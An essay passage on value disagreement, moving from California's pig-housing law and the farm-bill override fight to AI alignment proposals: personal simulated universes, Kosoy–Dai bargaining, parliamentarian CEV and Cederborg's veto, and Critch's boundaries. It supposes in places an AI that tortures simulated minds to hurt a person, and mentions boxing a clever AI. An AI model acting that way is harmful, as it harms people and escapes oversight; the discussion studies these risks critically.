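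Kavanaugh's word "impose" is too strong, because the Iowan can keep his stalls and sell to the other 87 per cent of the market. But he is right that the method works for any moral view. Gorsuch's reasoning requires only that Californians object, whether or not the pigs suffer. People in other states object just as sincerely to other things.

The pigs' own interests did not count in Gorsuch's opinion, which would have given them no protection if the vote had gone the other way. He referred to the moral and health interests of California's residents, and in *The implications of the US Supreme Court upholding Prop 12*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor points out that Gorsuch almost certainly meant the human residents.

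### Refusing to trade

The rulers at Augsburg were more cautious about boycotts than Nozick. Their peace forbade any of them to cut another off from food or interfere with his trade, which makes sense because a neighbour who withholds grain can starve a town. Declining to buy someone's pork is much milder, though it could do as much harm to a region that lives by selling one product to one customer.

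Refusing to buy a product works best for large customers. If Vermont alone, with about 0.2 per cent of the country's people, had passed Proposition 12, most farmers would probably have stopped selling pork there rather than change their barns. People who object strongly to a product are also less likely to buy it, so they have less influence over its producers. A community of vegetarians would have none, since it has no purchases to withdraw.

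Even a customer as large as California gets only part of what it wants. It can insist on pork from sows that can turn around, but farmers may go on using narrow stalls for pork sold elsewhere. Its refusal to buy that pork may still win support in other states. Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, interviewed Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who earns about 5 per cent more for the pigs he sells in California, which gives him a reason to share Californians' preference about how Missouri's pigs are kept. He opposes attempts to override California's law and is afraid of losing that market.

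Some American abolitionists also refused to buy goods made with slave labour. From the 1820s, Quakers and others opened shops that sold only goods made without it. The goods often cost more, few customers came, and northern mills kept buying southern cotton. Each shopper bore the extra cost alone and had almost no effect on the plantations. Proposition 12 avoids this problem by also binding the 37 per cent who voted against it, but that makes it harder to defend as a simple choice not to buy.

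### The attempt to override California

Everyone in the *Ross* case agreed that Congress could override laws like Proposition 12. In 2025 Ashley Hinson, a Republican congresswoman from Iowa, introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying their standards for farm animals to producers in other states. According to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, section 12006 of the House's 2026 farm bill, a large package of farm and food policy, contains nearly identical language. The House passed that bill on 30 April. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version, without the override, on 16 September.

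Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, wants the final law to protect farmers from a "patchwork of conflicting state mandates", according to KIOW's *Ernst Welcomes Farm Bill Progress, More Work Needed* (2026). The worry is reasonable, though a farmer can satisfy several minimum pen sizes by building to the largest. The burden becomes serious if states make rules that contradict each other, or if each requires its own inspectors. The American Veterinary Medical Association also supports the override. It wrote in a letter that California's requirements are unscientific and limit how vets can care for particular animals, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). If that is right, Californians who meant to help the sows may be making some of them worse off. The Animal Welfare Institute rejects this and has asked the association to withdraw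 its support.

Opponents fear that the override would affect much more than pig housing. The New York City Bar Association's *Opposition to the Save Our Bacon Act* mentions threats to state laws on food safety and consumer protection.

At the end of November 2026, Republicans had less than three weeks to pass a farm bill before the holiday break, and Democrats would take control of both chambers in January. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the biggest obstacle was a dispute about food aid, not pork. On 4 December, SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026) reported that a group of House Republicans had warned their leaders that the override could prevent a deal. Proposition 12 was still in force.

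After an override, California could still ban narrow stalls on its own farms, but this would help few pigs because the state has few pig farms. Individual Californians could still refuse to buy pork from pigs kept in such stalls, as the abolitionists' customers refused slave-grown cotton, but the state could no longer ban its sale.

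## A simulated universe for each person

Californians had some influence over Iowa's pig farmers because the farmers wanted to sell them pork. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed domains that would need nothing from each other. An AI would give each person a simulated universe and fit it to that person's CEV, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. People in Hill would no longer share a stream, a market or a sky with people in Shore, or with each other.

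### Skipping the merger

Yampolskiy divides aligning an AI with human values into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that some method will solve the first part, and he sets aside how a computer should represent the values it learns. With these assumptions, he doesn't have to address the risk that an AI will grant a wish literally in a way that harms the person who made it.

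He thinks combining values is the hardest part, and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He cites moral philosophers' failure to agree for centuries, and proofs by voting theorists such as Kenneth Arrow that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. He therefore proposes to skip this part by giving each person a universe that has to suit only them, so that nobody has to compromise.

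A commenter in the online discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects people to largely converge on questions like whether slavery is wrong, partly because human brains are so similar. People may never agree about ice cream, but they can eat different flavours. If the commenter is right, people hardly need separate universes to settle moral questions. If people don't converge, moving into separate universes won't end their disagreement, because they will still disagree about what anyone may do anywhere.

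Learning even one person's values may also be very hard. Yampolskiy describes a defunct project that tried to word common wishes so that nothing could go wrong. Its wish for immortality specified how fast wounds should heal and which calendar defined a year, and it included a phrase the wisher could say five times to die. He admits the wording was still far from foolproof. Such a mistake could be harder to notice in a personal universe, where everyone the owner meets is part of the same design.

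### What the owners would still share

Yampolskiy imagines simulations so detailed that people inside could not tell them from base reality, the physical world in which the computers run. A person could enter as software, or robots could look after their body while the simulation supplied everything they saw and felt. The owner of a universe could make it hard or dangerous, and could live in it as a king, a slave or a villain. The other inhabitants could act like people but feel nothing, like characters in a video game. An undo button could reverse anything the owner regretted.

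An AI in charge of base reality would have to share out computing power and stop people from breaking into each other's universes. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, or hundreds for each person now alive. But he also suggests copying people at different ages and giving each copy its own universe. If every copy received a full share of computing power, people could get more by copying themselves. A rule that copies must divide one share would prevent this, but somebody has to choose the rule for everyone, so people cannot completely avoid combining their values.

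Yampolskiy leaves the security of the computers to future work, though he thinks base reality will be easier to protect once most people have moved out of it. He expects a few people with extreme preferences to try to sabotage other universes. He also wants researchers to study how living in a "fake" world affects people. He acknowledges the difficulty of measuring how well a universe suits its owner, and suggests asking owners both while they are inside it and while they watch a recording of themselves from outside.

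He says that if one universe's AI failed, the damage would be limited to the simulation and its virtual inhabitants, but this overlooks the owner, who also lives there. When he republished the proposal in a journal as *Metaverse* (2022), he again assumed that AI could learn each person's values.

### Private utopias as a lower bound

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy used a similar idea for a more modest purpose in 2021, in the comments on Wei Dai's essay "Morality Is Scary". Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worried that most people's morality comes from competing for status within their group, and that an AI that served such values faithfully might produce horrible futures. Part of him feared many of these futures more than one in which an AI wiped out all life to make paperclips.

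Kosoy replied that a reasonable way of combining people's values should do at least as well as giving each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wished. She claimed only that this future was easy to imagine and far better than a universe turned into paperclips, not that it was the best possible one.

Dai pointed out that she was assuming somebody had already found a reasonable way to combine values, which some alignment researchers did not consider part of their job. He also doubted that isolation would suit people who spend so much of their lives competing for status. He asked what would stop people from simulating their enemies to punish them, or creating low-status people to lord it over.

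Kosoy answered that a private utopia could contain any number of people created by the AI, and that groups who agreed could share one. Nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. But owners could create people to dominate, and she admitted that this could be bad.

Dai also worried that most private utopias might waste their resources, producing very little value by utilitarian standards. He guessed that Kosoy's lower bound lay about midway between a paperclip future and the best possible one on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the paperclip future is worth 1 and the best future is worth a trillion, the midpoint is a million. That is a million times better than the paperclip future, but a utilitarian would find it almost as disappointing as extinction because it is only a millionth as good as the best future.

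This did not trouble Kosoy, who is not a utilitarian and doubts that many people are. She thought a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loves to make happier minds from their atoms. Dai said he was not a utilitarian either. He was unsure what his values should be and wanted a future that would not be a huge disappointment if he later decided that something like utilitarianism was right.

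There may be room for both of them. If most people were content with modest universes, the AI could leave the remaining galaxies unused until people like Dai had made up their minds. But the other owners would have to give up their claims to those galaxies, and some of them might want a larger universe.

### Bargaining over private universes

Dai also asked why the combined values would protect a hated person. If a large group wanted to simulate someone to punish him, and only he and a few others objected, the result might be a ban on simulating anyone except him.

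Kosoy considered a bargain among all living people, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She conceded that the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains, might treat a hated person badly. Suppose a thousand people hate Max. If they leave him alone, he gains 10 compared with dying and each of them gains 100. If they punish him, he gains 1 and each of them gains 101. Punishing him divides his gain by 10 but multiplies the product of the others' gains by about 21,000 (1.01 to the power of 1,000), so the Nash solution favours punishment.

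Kosoy preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of the best they could hope for and makes that fraction as large as possible. Max would then face only about a 1 per cent chance of punishment. But this rule works badly when some people's demands are so extreme that any outcome acceptable to them is terrible for everyone else. She at first thought that the AI might have to exclude such people, but later proposed a procedure that reduces the need to exclude anyone.

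The procedure begins by removing what she called nosy preferences, which are roughly crossing preferences. Let xᵢ be everything that person i experiences, x₋ᵢ what the other people experience, and y everything else that matters to anyone but that nobody observes directly. The AI replaces each person's utility function u with

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of u(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′.

Person i's preferences are first altered by assuming that everyone else's experiences are exactly as person i would like them to be. People bargain once with these altered preferences, then again with their real ones. The result of the first round is the disagreement point for the second.

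For example, Sam from Shore wants to dance on the sacred day, and Hanna from Hill wants to stage plays that mock Shore's ancestors. Each gets 10 from a universe exactly to their taste, loses 1 by giving up their own pastime, and loses 6 if the other pursues theirs. In the first round, they act as if neither minded what the other does, so Sam dances, Hanna stages her plays, and each ends up with 4. In the second round, they can agree to give up both pastimes, which leaves each with 9.

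This procedure also helps prevent the extortion that worried Forethought. The first round gives people what they want for themselves, so nobody gets a universe full of cruelty just to use it as a threat. But people could lie about what they want. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer to bargain for them. Dai replied that the lawyers would lie too, by claiming that their clients would rather die than accept outcomes they could tolerate. If enough lawyers did this, there might be no agreement. Kosoy agreed that lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed alternatives, such as perfect lie detectors and having the AI inspect uploaded minds.

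At the end of the exchange, Dai feared that an AI might stop people from ever working out what they should value. Kosoy thought that people's values are largely genetic and fixed, and that much moral talk is strategic. She added that even if people do form their values by reflection, an AI that disrupts this would already fail a single person, so researchers should study the problem with one person first. Dai found that reasonable and asked where she had explained her theory of values. She said she had thought of writing it up but had not felt motivated enough.

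Dai told another commenter he feared that people might ask an AI to make them more moral when they partly want fewer doubts about what they already believe. The owner of a personal universe could easily lose those doubts, because everything in it adjusts to suit them.

### Someone who wants real companions

Suppose Hanna wants to spend her life with her friend Ruben. Her AI could create a character who talks exactly like him but feels nothing. Yampolskiy thinks the owners of simulated universes should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing is real. If Hanna forgot, she would never notice the difference between the character and Ruben. But she wanted Ruben's company, and forgetting would only keep her from finding out that she didn't have it.

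The AI could instead create a new person who has real feelings. Someone who just wants company might be very happy with this, and the friendship would be real. But the universe would then have two people in it, and the new person might want something different from what Hanna wants.

If she wants Ruben himself, he has to agree. Yampolskiy would let people visit each other's universes or share one, though he accepts that a shared universe suits each of them less well, and he wants them to have a "divorce" option. Ruben may also want to live with his sister, who wants to live with her husband, who will not leave his parents. If they all got their wish, they would soon have a village and disagree about how to run it. Visits would help, but some people also want to live near others. The article *Masters of the Metaverse* predicts that virtual reality will become a place where billions of people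 meet to do business, shop and have fun, which is much closer to an ordinary society than to a private universe.

And Ruben may not want to live with Hanna at all. Separate universes protect him from her, but her wish still conflicts with his.

### Someone who cares about the base world

A botanist who loves the Amazon could have a simulated rainforest that includes every beetle. But if she wants the real forest to survive, the simulation would not satisfy that preference. She might spend centuries happily walking among simulated trees while machines cleared the real forest to build more computers.

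Everyone's computers depend on the same base world, so its future remains a shared decision. Kosoy's procedure treats it as one, because the forest belongs to y, and the first round does not remove preferences about y. The botanist would bargain with people who wanted the land for computers or for other uses. Yampolskiy expects most people to leave base reality, which implies that some would stay, but he does not say what rights they would have.

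Even preferences about one's own universe affect other people through the base world. Graham argues in *Are All Preferences Nosy?* that all other preferences share some of the features that make nosy preferences objectionable, once we consider what acting on them requires and leads to. If Hanna wants an enormous universe, her wish is not about anyone else, but satisfying it takes computing power that Sam could have used.

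### Someone who objects to another person's universe

Suppose a farmer's private universe contains pigs in narrow stalls, and the woman in Hill finds out. If the pigs are characters without feelings, she may have no objection, but she needs some way to know this. The AI in charge could inspect the farmer's universe and tell her, though he would lose some privacy.

If the pigs can suffer, she objects as much as she did when they were in Shore. Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are strictly better for everyone except people who value making other people's universes less suited to their owners. That exception doesn't cover her, because she has nothing against the farmer and would be delighted if he grew apples instead. His claim is true only if the exception includes everyone who cares what happens in other universes. That is probably most people, since few would be indifferent to a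 universe full of torture.

Kosoy thought that people mostly care little about what happens far from them, though they may pretend to care more. She asked what would happen if most people were disgusted by gay sex and didn't want it to happen anywhere. She would rather accept things she disapproves of happening far away than let other people control her life. This is a convincing defence of what consenting adults do together, but it doesn't extend to the pigs, because they had no choice.

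Kosoy's procedure can help the woman somewhat. It ignores preferences about the experiences of other "users", meaning people alive when the AI is launched. The pigs are not users, so their suffering seems to belong to y, and the woman's concern for them would count from the first round. Her objection to Sam's dancing would not, because Sam is a user. But the procedure does not really distinguish pity from disapproval. If the farmer created people who danced on the sacred day, Hill's objection to their dancing would count as well.

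Kosoy also considered a stronger version that would ignore preferences about y too if a person's demands were very extreme. She was willing to apply it to anyone who thinks that only reducing suffering matters, even if everybody died as a result. Another commenter worried that this version might also ignore the preferences of altruists who fear that the future will contain terrible suffering. For them, a future of private universes could be worse than extinction, so it would not be a lower bound.

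### Leaving a universe that somebody else owns

An owner can't ask to leave a universe if she has forgotten that anything exists outside it. Alexander's UniGov sends teachers to tell children about the other islands. The authority here would have to do something similar for adults, perhaps by waking each owner every ten years and asking whether she wants to go back in.

The other inhabitants have a much bigger problem if they can feel. In Nozick's thought experiment, the monarch's servants could imagine another world and move there. A servant whom an AI creates for a king's private universe can't do that. He has never lived anywhere else, has no other community to go to, and exists only as long as the king's computers run him. If the king presses the undo button to take back an insult, he may also erase an hour of the servant's life.

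Yampolskiy would let people who choose to share a universe separate later, but not the characters in it, which is reasonable as long as the characters feel nothing. Kosoy would allow inhabitants who do feel, but they would not be users, so their treatment would depend entirely on what the people alive at the launch wanted for them. She thought this was enough, because it would count the preferences of anyone who wants future people to live well. But the servant's only protection against the king would then be that strangers in other universes care about the servant.

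The authority could instead give every created person a right to leave and enough computing power to live on. If that power came from a common supply, owners could create millions of people to claim it on their behalf. Taking it from the owner's share would be safer. A king who created nine servants might then have to give up nine tenths of his universe if they all left, so he would have a strong reason to treat them well, or to make do with servants who feel nothing.

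An owner could also have the AI design servants who never want to leave. Nozick excluded such people from his thought experiment, but a real authority would have to forbid owners to create them. It could not wait for complaints, because these servants would never make any.

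## Parliamentarian CEV and a say over preferences about oneself

Yudkowsky outlined parliamentarian CEV, a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which an AI gives each living person a delegate to represent their extrapolated wishes. The delegates negotiate over what the AI should do with everything. Unlike the owners of Yampolskiy's universes, people don't start with a domain of their own, but their delegates may bargain for one, such as a private universe or an island.

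### How the parliament works

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the parliament in 2009 for a single person who is unsure which ethical theory is right. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in Kant's ethics would give each theory that share of the seats. If the delegates expected a simple majority vote, the utilitarians could ignore the Kantians. So Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates must act as though even a few votes could decide the outcome, the majority has a reason to make concessions. Delegates can also give way on questions that matter little under their theory in return for getting their way on one that matters a lot.

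Yudkowsky adopted the parliamentary model for CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories, because it lets a few people with a strong preference prevail over many with a weak one. The woman in Hill would have a delegate but the pigs would not, because Yudkowsky includes only living humans. He does so partly because the extrapolated wishes of other mammals might be very strange, and partly because people who care nothing for animals could reasonably object to giving them votes. The woman would therefore have to use some of her own bargaining power on the pigs' behalf.

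### Cake and lashes

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), the AI researcher Thomas Cederborg argued that this parliament gives extra influence to anyone who wants others to suffer for its own sake. His example involves billions of people and torments lasting 10¹⁵ years, but a smaller example with five people, some cake and a whip is enough to show how this happens.

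Victor believes that the other four people are heretics who deserve a whipping. He isn't bluffing to get more cake. The AI can do one of three things, and the numbers show how much each person wants each of them:

| | Each of the four | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Cake for everyone | 10 | 5 |
| Ten lashes for each of the four | −100 | 50 |
| A hundred lashes for each of the four | −1,000 | 100 |

Without a deal, four delegates will vote for cake and Victor's will vote for a hundred lashes. They must treat this as an 80 per cent chance of cake and a 20 per cent chance of a hundred lashes. For each of the four, that is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192. For Victor it is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. Ten lashes would be better than this for all five, so their delegates all vote for it. If they could also choose numbers in between, they might agree on fewer lashes. But Victor's delegate will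 not accept cake alone, which is worth only 5 to him.

The four delegates feared a lottery that never takes place. If all four had voted for cake anyway, cake would have won by four votes to one.

The four do badly because their disagreement point is −192, which makes ten lashes look like a gain of 92. Suppose instead that everyone's wishes stay the same, but the AI does nothing unless the delegates agree, and everyone values this at 0. The four then refuse any lashes, and Victor accepts cake because it is better than nothing.

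Victor's influence also grows with his cruelty. If the most he wanted was one lash for each of the others, which they value at −10, they would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 without a deal. They would then reject a deal that made one lash certain, though they might give him some of their cake. If he wanted a thousand lashes for each of them, which they value at −10,000, they would expect −1,992 without a deal and would vote for a hundred lashes to avoid the risk of a thousand.

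The parliament helps a vegan because the other delegates will give up cruelty to animals in return for small concessions. But Victor can demand large concessions for not whipping his victims, because they care so much about avoiding it.

The same flaw did little harm in Bostrom's original setting. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, a 2024 essay by Cederborg and a collaborator, points out that a person is unlikely to believe in an ethical theory whose main demand is that other ethical theories suffer. But among billions of people, some will want others to suffer.

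### How much a cruel minority could take

In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to his account of CEV in which he accepted the argument. He supposes that 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, then without a deal an ordinary delegate expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than nothing, so the cruel 1 per cent could demand every resource in the universe in return for not building the hell, and the other delegates would agree.

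Yudkowsky calls the underlying condition negative skew, meaning that the same resources can harm a person far more in an enemy's hands than they can help in a friend's. He thought this problem was more than enough reason not to use the imaginary lottery as the disagreement point. He added that anyone who could not reliably see such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. His account had described the parliament since 2016, apparently without anyone noticing the flaw.

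The size of the danger depends on the number of cruel people multiplied by how much worse hell is than heaven is good. If one person in ten thousand were cruel, the same calculation would give about 0.99, and the others would give up only about a hundredth of what they could have had. One commenter suggested that future minds might be capable of joy as intense as the worst suffering, which would eliminate the skew. If 1 per cent of people were cruel, ordinary delegates would then expect 0.98. Cederborg thinks the skew would be enormous, because a very clever AI trying to horrify one particular person could invent things no human can imagine. Nobody can measure the skew, but his guess seems safer to plan for.

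### Whether Victor would have a seat

Some readers of Cederborg's post thought the problem came from letting people's utilities fall without limit. Suppose that no outcome can count as worse than −100. A hundred lashes then count as no worse than ten, and each of the four expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 without a deal. Accepting the ten lashes would give them −100, so they refuse, and cake wins. Cederborg grants that his result would not follow if the delegates rated the agreed punishment as close to the worst possible, but he replies that this would describe people poorly, since the AI could always think of something much worse. The four do prefer ten lashes to a hundred, so a limit protects them by making their delegates ignore something they care about.

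Another reader asked why the designers should not exclude fanatics. Leaving people out could start a fight over who counts, but fanatics are so unpopular that few would fight for them. Cederborg answers that the extra influence would then pass to whichever remaining people most wanted to hurt others.

It may also be hard to tell who the fanatics are. Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who say the same things. Todd wants the suffering to stop. Jeff assumes that people eat meat only because they are badly informed, and when he learns that many would go on eating it after long reflection, he wants them punished. In a debate it is fair to treat everyone who says these things as a Todd, because a Todd could not prove that he is not a Jeff. But in the parliament a single Jeff could have more influence than a large number of Todds. If Hill sent thousands of people who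 pity Shore's pigs and one who wants the farmers locked in the stalls, that one person could affect the result more than all the others.

An AI that could extrapolate people's wishes could presumably tell Todd from Jeff, but somebody would still have to tell it whom to exclude. Yudkowsky has a procedure that might do this, though he designed it in case most people turned out to be "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI works out everyone's CEV, then checks whether the project's contributors would accept it, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they would not, it recalculates the CEV without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI shuts down.

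The second attempt would probably exclude Victor's wishes, though it might not if he sincerely thinks that a whipping is good for heretics. The procedure reaches a second attempt only if the contributors object to the first, and they might not object if they settled their own differences in the same kind of parliament and one of them was like Victor.

The most hopeful objection is that extrapolation would change what people like Victor want. One commenter guessed that no human being would still favour eternal torture after learning more and thinking it over. Cederborg replies that Victor's morality combines common views. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and many also blame a person who could punish a serious crime and chooses not to. Another commenter cited a survey in which more than 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if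 it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with such a statement on a form has no consequences, and the respondents had not reflected in the way CEV requires, so the figure is weak evidence about what they would want after such reflection. But there is also no good evidence that such wishes would disappear. The designers could choose a method of extrapolation guaranteed to remove them, but they would then be deciding what people ought to want instead of finding out what they would want.

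### A veto over hostile wishes

Cederborg would rather leave Victor's values unchanged and give the four a say over what the AI does with them. His modification adds a rule to the parliament. The AI counts a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for his wellbeing or if he would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule protects everyone else whose wishes the AI draws on.

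Victor's delegate cannot bargain over his wish to have the four whipped, because the wish is about them, does not express concern for them, and would not have their approval. The delegate can still bargain over cake. Without the threat of a hundred lashes, the four no longer have a reason to accept ten.

Kosoy's procedure for private universes reintroduces people's preferences about one another in its second round, but Cederborg's rule permanently excludes the hostile ones. Cederborg's rule also separates pity from spite, which the tests proposed for Sen's paradox could not do. This is because the rule depends on whether a wish is kind and, if it isn't, on whether the person it concerns objects to it.

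Under territorial borders, the daughter in Hill who has lost her faith must leave to escape the sacred day. Cederborg's rule protects her wherever she lives. If her elders want the AI to keep her at home for the family's honour, the AI ignores them, and she doesn't have to find another community that will take her in. But the rule gives her no land and no control over her surroundings. It restricts the AI's aims, not what her elders do themselves, so whether they may lock her door depends on what the delegates agree.

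### Which preferences are about her

Victor wants heretics punished but might not have anyone in particular in mind. The rule would be useless if he could avoid it by never naming anyone, so a preference about a group has to count as a preference about each of its members.

It is harder to tell whom some preferences are about. Cederborg describes Bob, who cannot bear the thought of an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, and who thinks any powerful AI that leaves heretics unpunished is unethical. Bob's wish is about the AI, but the AI could satisfy it only by hurting people like Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic. Cederborg used Bob in 2025 to criticise somebody else's proposal, but Bob is also a problem for Cederborg's own rule. If the AI considers only what a preference mentions, Bob's preference is allowed and Dave suffers. But almost every preference, even Hanna's wish for an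 enormous universe, is about almost everyone if the AI considers everything the preference would lead to.

A workable line probably exists between the two, perhaps one that covers a preference if satisfying it requires treating a person in a particular way. Cederborg has not drawn one, and he acknowledges that the feature is underspecified and that many cases will be unclear. He still thinks it is useful, because some proposals plainly lack it and designers can reject those.

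Delegates still bargain over preferences about things other than people. The pigs have no delegates, so they can't veto what others want done to them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page argued that the preferences that matter most to altruists are about the world at large, and that these almost always conflict because acting on any of them takes resources. Cederborg's rule doesn't resolve these conflicts, though it does remove a different, very dangerous kind.

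### Kind wishes she does not want

Cederborg keeps compassionate external preferences, whereas Dworkin would ignore all external preferences. If a stranger hopes that Steve will recover from an illness, the AI may count that hope without asking Steve.

It is hard to decide what counts as concern for somebody's wellbeing. Suppose Victor has a sister who loves the four heretics and believes that ten lashes would save their souls. By her own idea of wellbeing, her wish is as kind as the wish for Steve's recovery. If the AI uses her idea, her wish counts, and the heretics are again at risk of being whipped. If it uses the heretics' own idea, they are safe, but the exception for kind wishes adds little, since people would approve of most wishes that are good for them by their own standards. If it uses a standard that the designers chose, the designers have decided one of the questions on which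 communities disagree most, and have done so for everyone.

The heretics' own idea seems the best choice of these. It would still let the AI help someone who is too proud to approve of help but would be glad of it afterwards. But a small child may have no idea yet of what is good for her, so the AI would have to use what she would think later. Yudkowsky's worry about the baby whose wishes never lead it to grow up applies here too.

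The rule would also change how people deal with crime. A murderer is unlikely to approve of the wish to see him suffer, so the AI would ignore that wish, even if it came from the victim's family. The AI could still count the family's wish to be safe, which is about themselves, and lock him up for that reason. Many people would welcome this. For those who believe in retribution, the AI would be ignoring a matter of justice, and they would have no say in that decision.

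### How far the argument reaches

Cederborg generalizes from the example to any AI that does what a group wants, including one that follows any version of CEV. He thinks such an AI would be worse than extinction for most individuals, because billions of other people would decide which preferences about Steve it adopts, and Steve would therefore have no reason to expect it to help rather than hurt him.

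It doesn't quite follow that Steve should expect disaster without a veto. He has no veto today over what strangers want for him, and most of them wish him mildly well. If an AI averaged those wishes sensibly, he would probably do fine. Cederborg's best support is that the parliament looked reasonable to capable people for years, even though it would have handed the future to its most cruel members. When a mistake could be that bad and that hard to see, it makes sense for Steve to want protection that doesn't depend on the designers having found every flaw. This supports adding the veto more strongly than it supports expecting disaster without one.

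### A mathematical boundary

Some researchers have tried to protect people by defining mathematically where each person ends and the rest of the world begins. The best-known attempt is by AI researcher Andrew Critch. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he uses "boundary" for an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Examples include cell membranes, a person's skin and national borders.

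Critch divides the world into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the system, and the environment, E, is everything outside. The boundary between them has an active part, A, that the inside mostly controls, and a passive part, P, that the outside mostly controls. A person acts through the active boundary, such as muscles and voice, and takes in the world through the passive boundary, the senses. For Hill, the council and the households would be the viscera, its envoys and outgoing ships would be the active boundary, and the customs post where everything arrives would be the passive boundary.

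In a perfect boundary, all influence passes through these channels. Statisticians call such a separating layer a Markov blanket. Critch measures how far a real boundary falls short by two flows of information, where a prime marks the next moment in time:

- **Infiltration** is I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P). It is what the environment can tell you about the next state of the inside and the active boundary that you could not have learned from the system itself.
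- **Exfiltration** is I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E). It is what the inside can tell you about the next state of the world outside that you could not have learned from the boundary and the environment.

If a smuggler lands on an empty beach at night and bribes a councillor, he changes Hill's affairs without passing through the customs post, and this is infiltration. If a spy gets the council's secrets out without using an official channel, it is exfiltration. A preacher who lands at the harbour with a permit causes no infiltration, even if he converts half the island. Critch's measures therefore identify influence that bypasses the proper channels, which is not the same as harmful influence.

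David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, suggested in 2023 that an AI should "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He liked this aim because it is much less ambitious than serving human values as a whole. It would also seem to cover pigs, since they are sentient. But an AI that looked only for breaches of the skin might close Shore's slaughterhouses and still allow its narrow stalls, which keep pigs from moving without cutting them.

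### Harm that crosses no boundary

The post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* treats low infiltration as a sign that nothing has pierced a person's membrane, and asks what violations of safety would involve no piercing. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, which Cederborg wrote in 2024, describes such a violation. An AI that wants to hurt Steve could create minds that he would care about, torment them far away and never tell him. Nothing Steve does or experiences would change, so infiltration would be zero. The AI would not have to spy on him either, because someone who already knew Steve and hates him could tell it what kind of minds to create.

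Hill has the same problem with Shore's pigs. Critch's measures precisely describe the perfect border that stops slurry and raiders, and by those measures Shore's pig stalls have no effect on Hill.

Designers could forbid the AI to create minds in order to hurt them, but Cederborg expects that an AI that wanted to hurt Steve would keep finding other ways. He compares blocking them all to shutting a very clever AI in a box by sealing every gap that humans can find. It would be safer if the AI never wanted to hurt Steve, so Cederborg argues that Steve's membrane has to extend to when the AI adopts preferences about Steve. This is another form of the veto from Cederborg's earlier post.

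Cederborg does not extend Steve's membrane to everything he cares about, because people's membranes would then overlap. If Steve wants an old monument restored and somebody else wants it left as a ruin, no AI can respect both membranes. A veto over preferences about oneself avoids this contradiction, since each person decides only about the wishes that concern them. The drawback is that the AI may do anything with the monument, and Steve may end up wishing that nobody had built the AI.

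One reader of the post would prefer not to build an AI that acts on its own. He wants humans to keep control of less independent systems, under the loosest and smallest world government that could prevent a catastrophe, with nations making their own laws beneath it. This resembles Alexander's UniGov. Cederborg replied that a list of necessary features could help here too, by persuading people to drop a dangerous project before they start it. In their essay, he and a collaborator add that people who had stopped all rival projects might still act in a hurry. For example, a coalition of governments might launch the best plan it knew of just before an election that could break it up.

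Giving people separate universes would not end the problem. In 2024 Cederborg criticised a plan called ELYSIUM, which would give each person a separate utopia and stop information from passing between the utopias. Bob would still believe that heretics must suffer, and his AI could create a mind modelled on Steve inside Bob's utopia and hurt it. One idea in the discussion that followed was to erase people from one another's memories, so that Bob would not know whom to look for. Cederborg answered that people leave traces in their families, friends and workplaces that a clever AI could piece together. Removing every trace would also require altering each conversation in which Steve's name had come up, and after enough of these changes it would be hard to work out what anyone had wanted.

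### Starting from separation

Critch also suggested using boundaries to set the disagreement point, so that everyone would stay on their own side if talks failed. Victor then couldn't threaten anyone, because without a deal he would have no access to the others. Critch hoped that people might accept this starting point as though they had all agreed to it in advance.

Cederborg objects that they could not all agree. He asks us to imagine two people with different religions, each of whom thinks the other is a heretic and that it is wrong to let heretics go unpunished. Neither will accept a starting point that leaves the other in peace. The same pair could block Dalrymple's plan for negotiations, which lets the AI consider only Pareto improvements, changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. If each thinks that any AI that spares the other is worse than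 no AI, no such changes exist, and the AI can do nothing for the remaining billions of people.

A commenter argued in 2025 that the gains might be big enough to persuade such people to compromise. If an AI can bake twenty cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, it could give each heretic one cake and the fanatic eleven. That would work with many fanatics, since people of hostile religions trade with each other every day. Cederborg replied that in a population of billions there will always be a few who would refuse any amount of cake.

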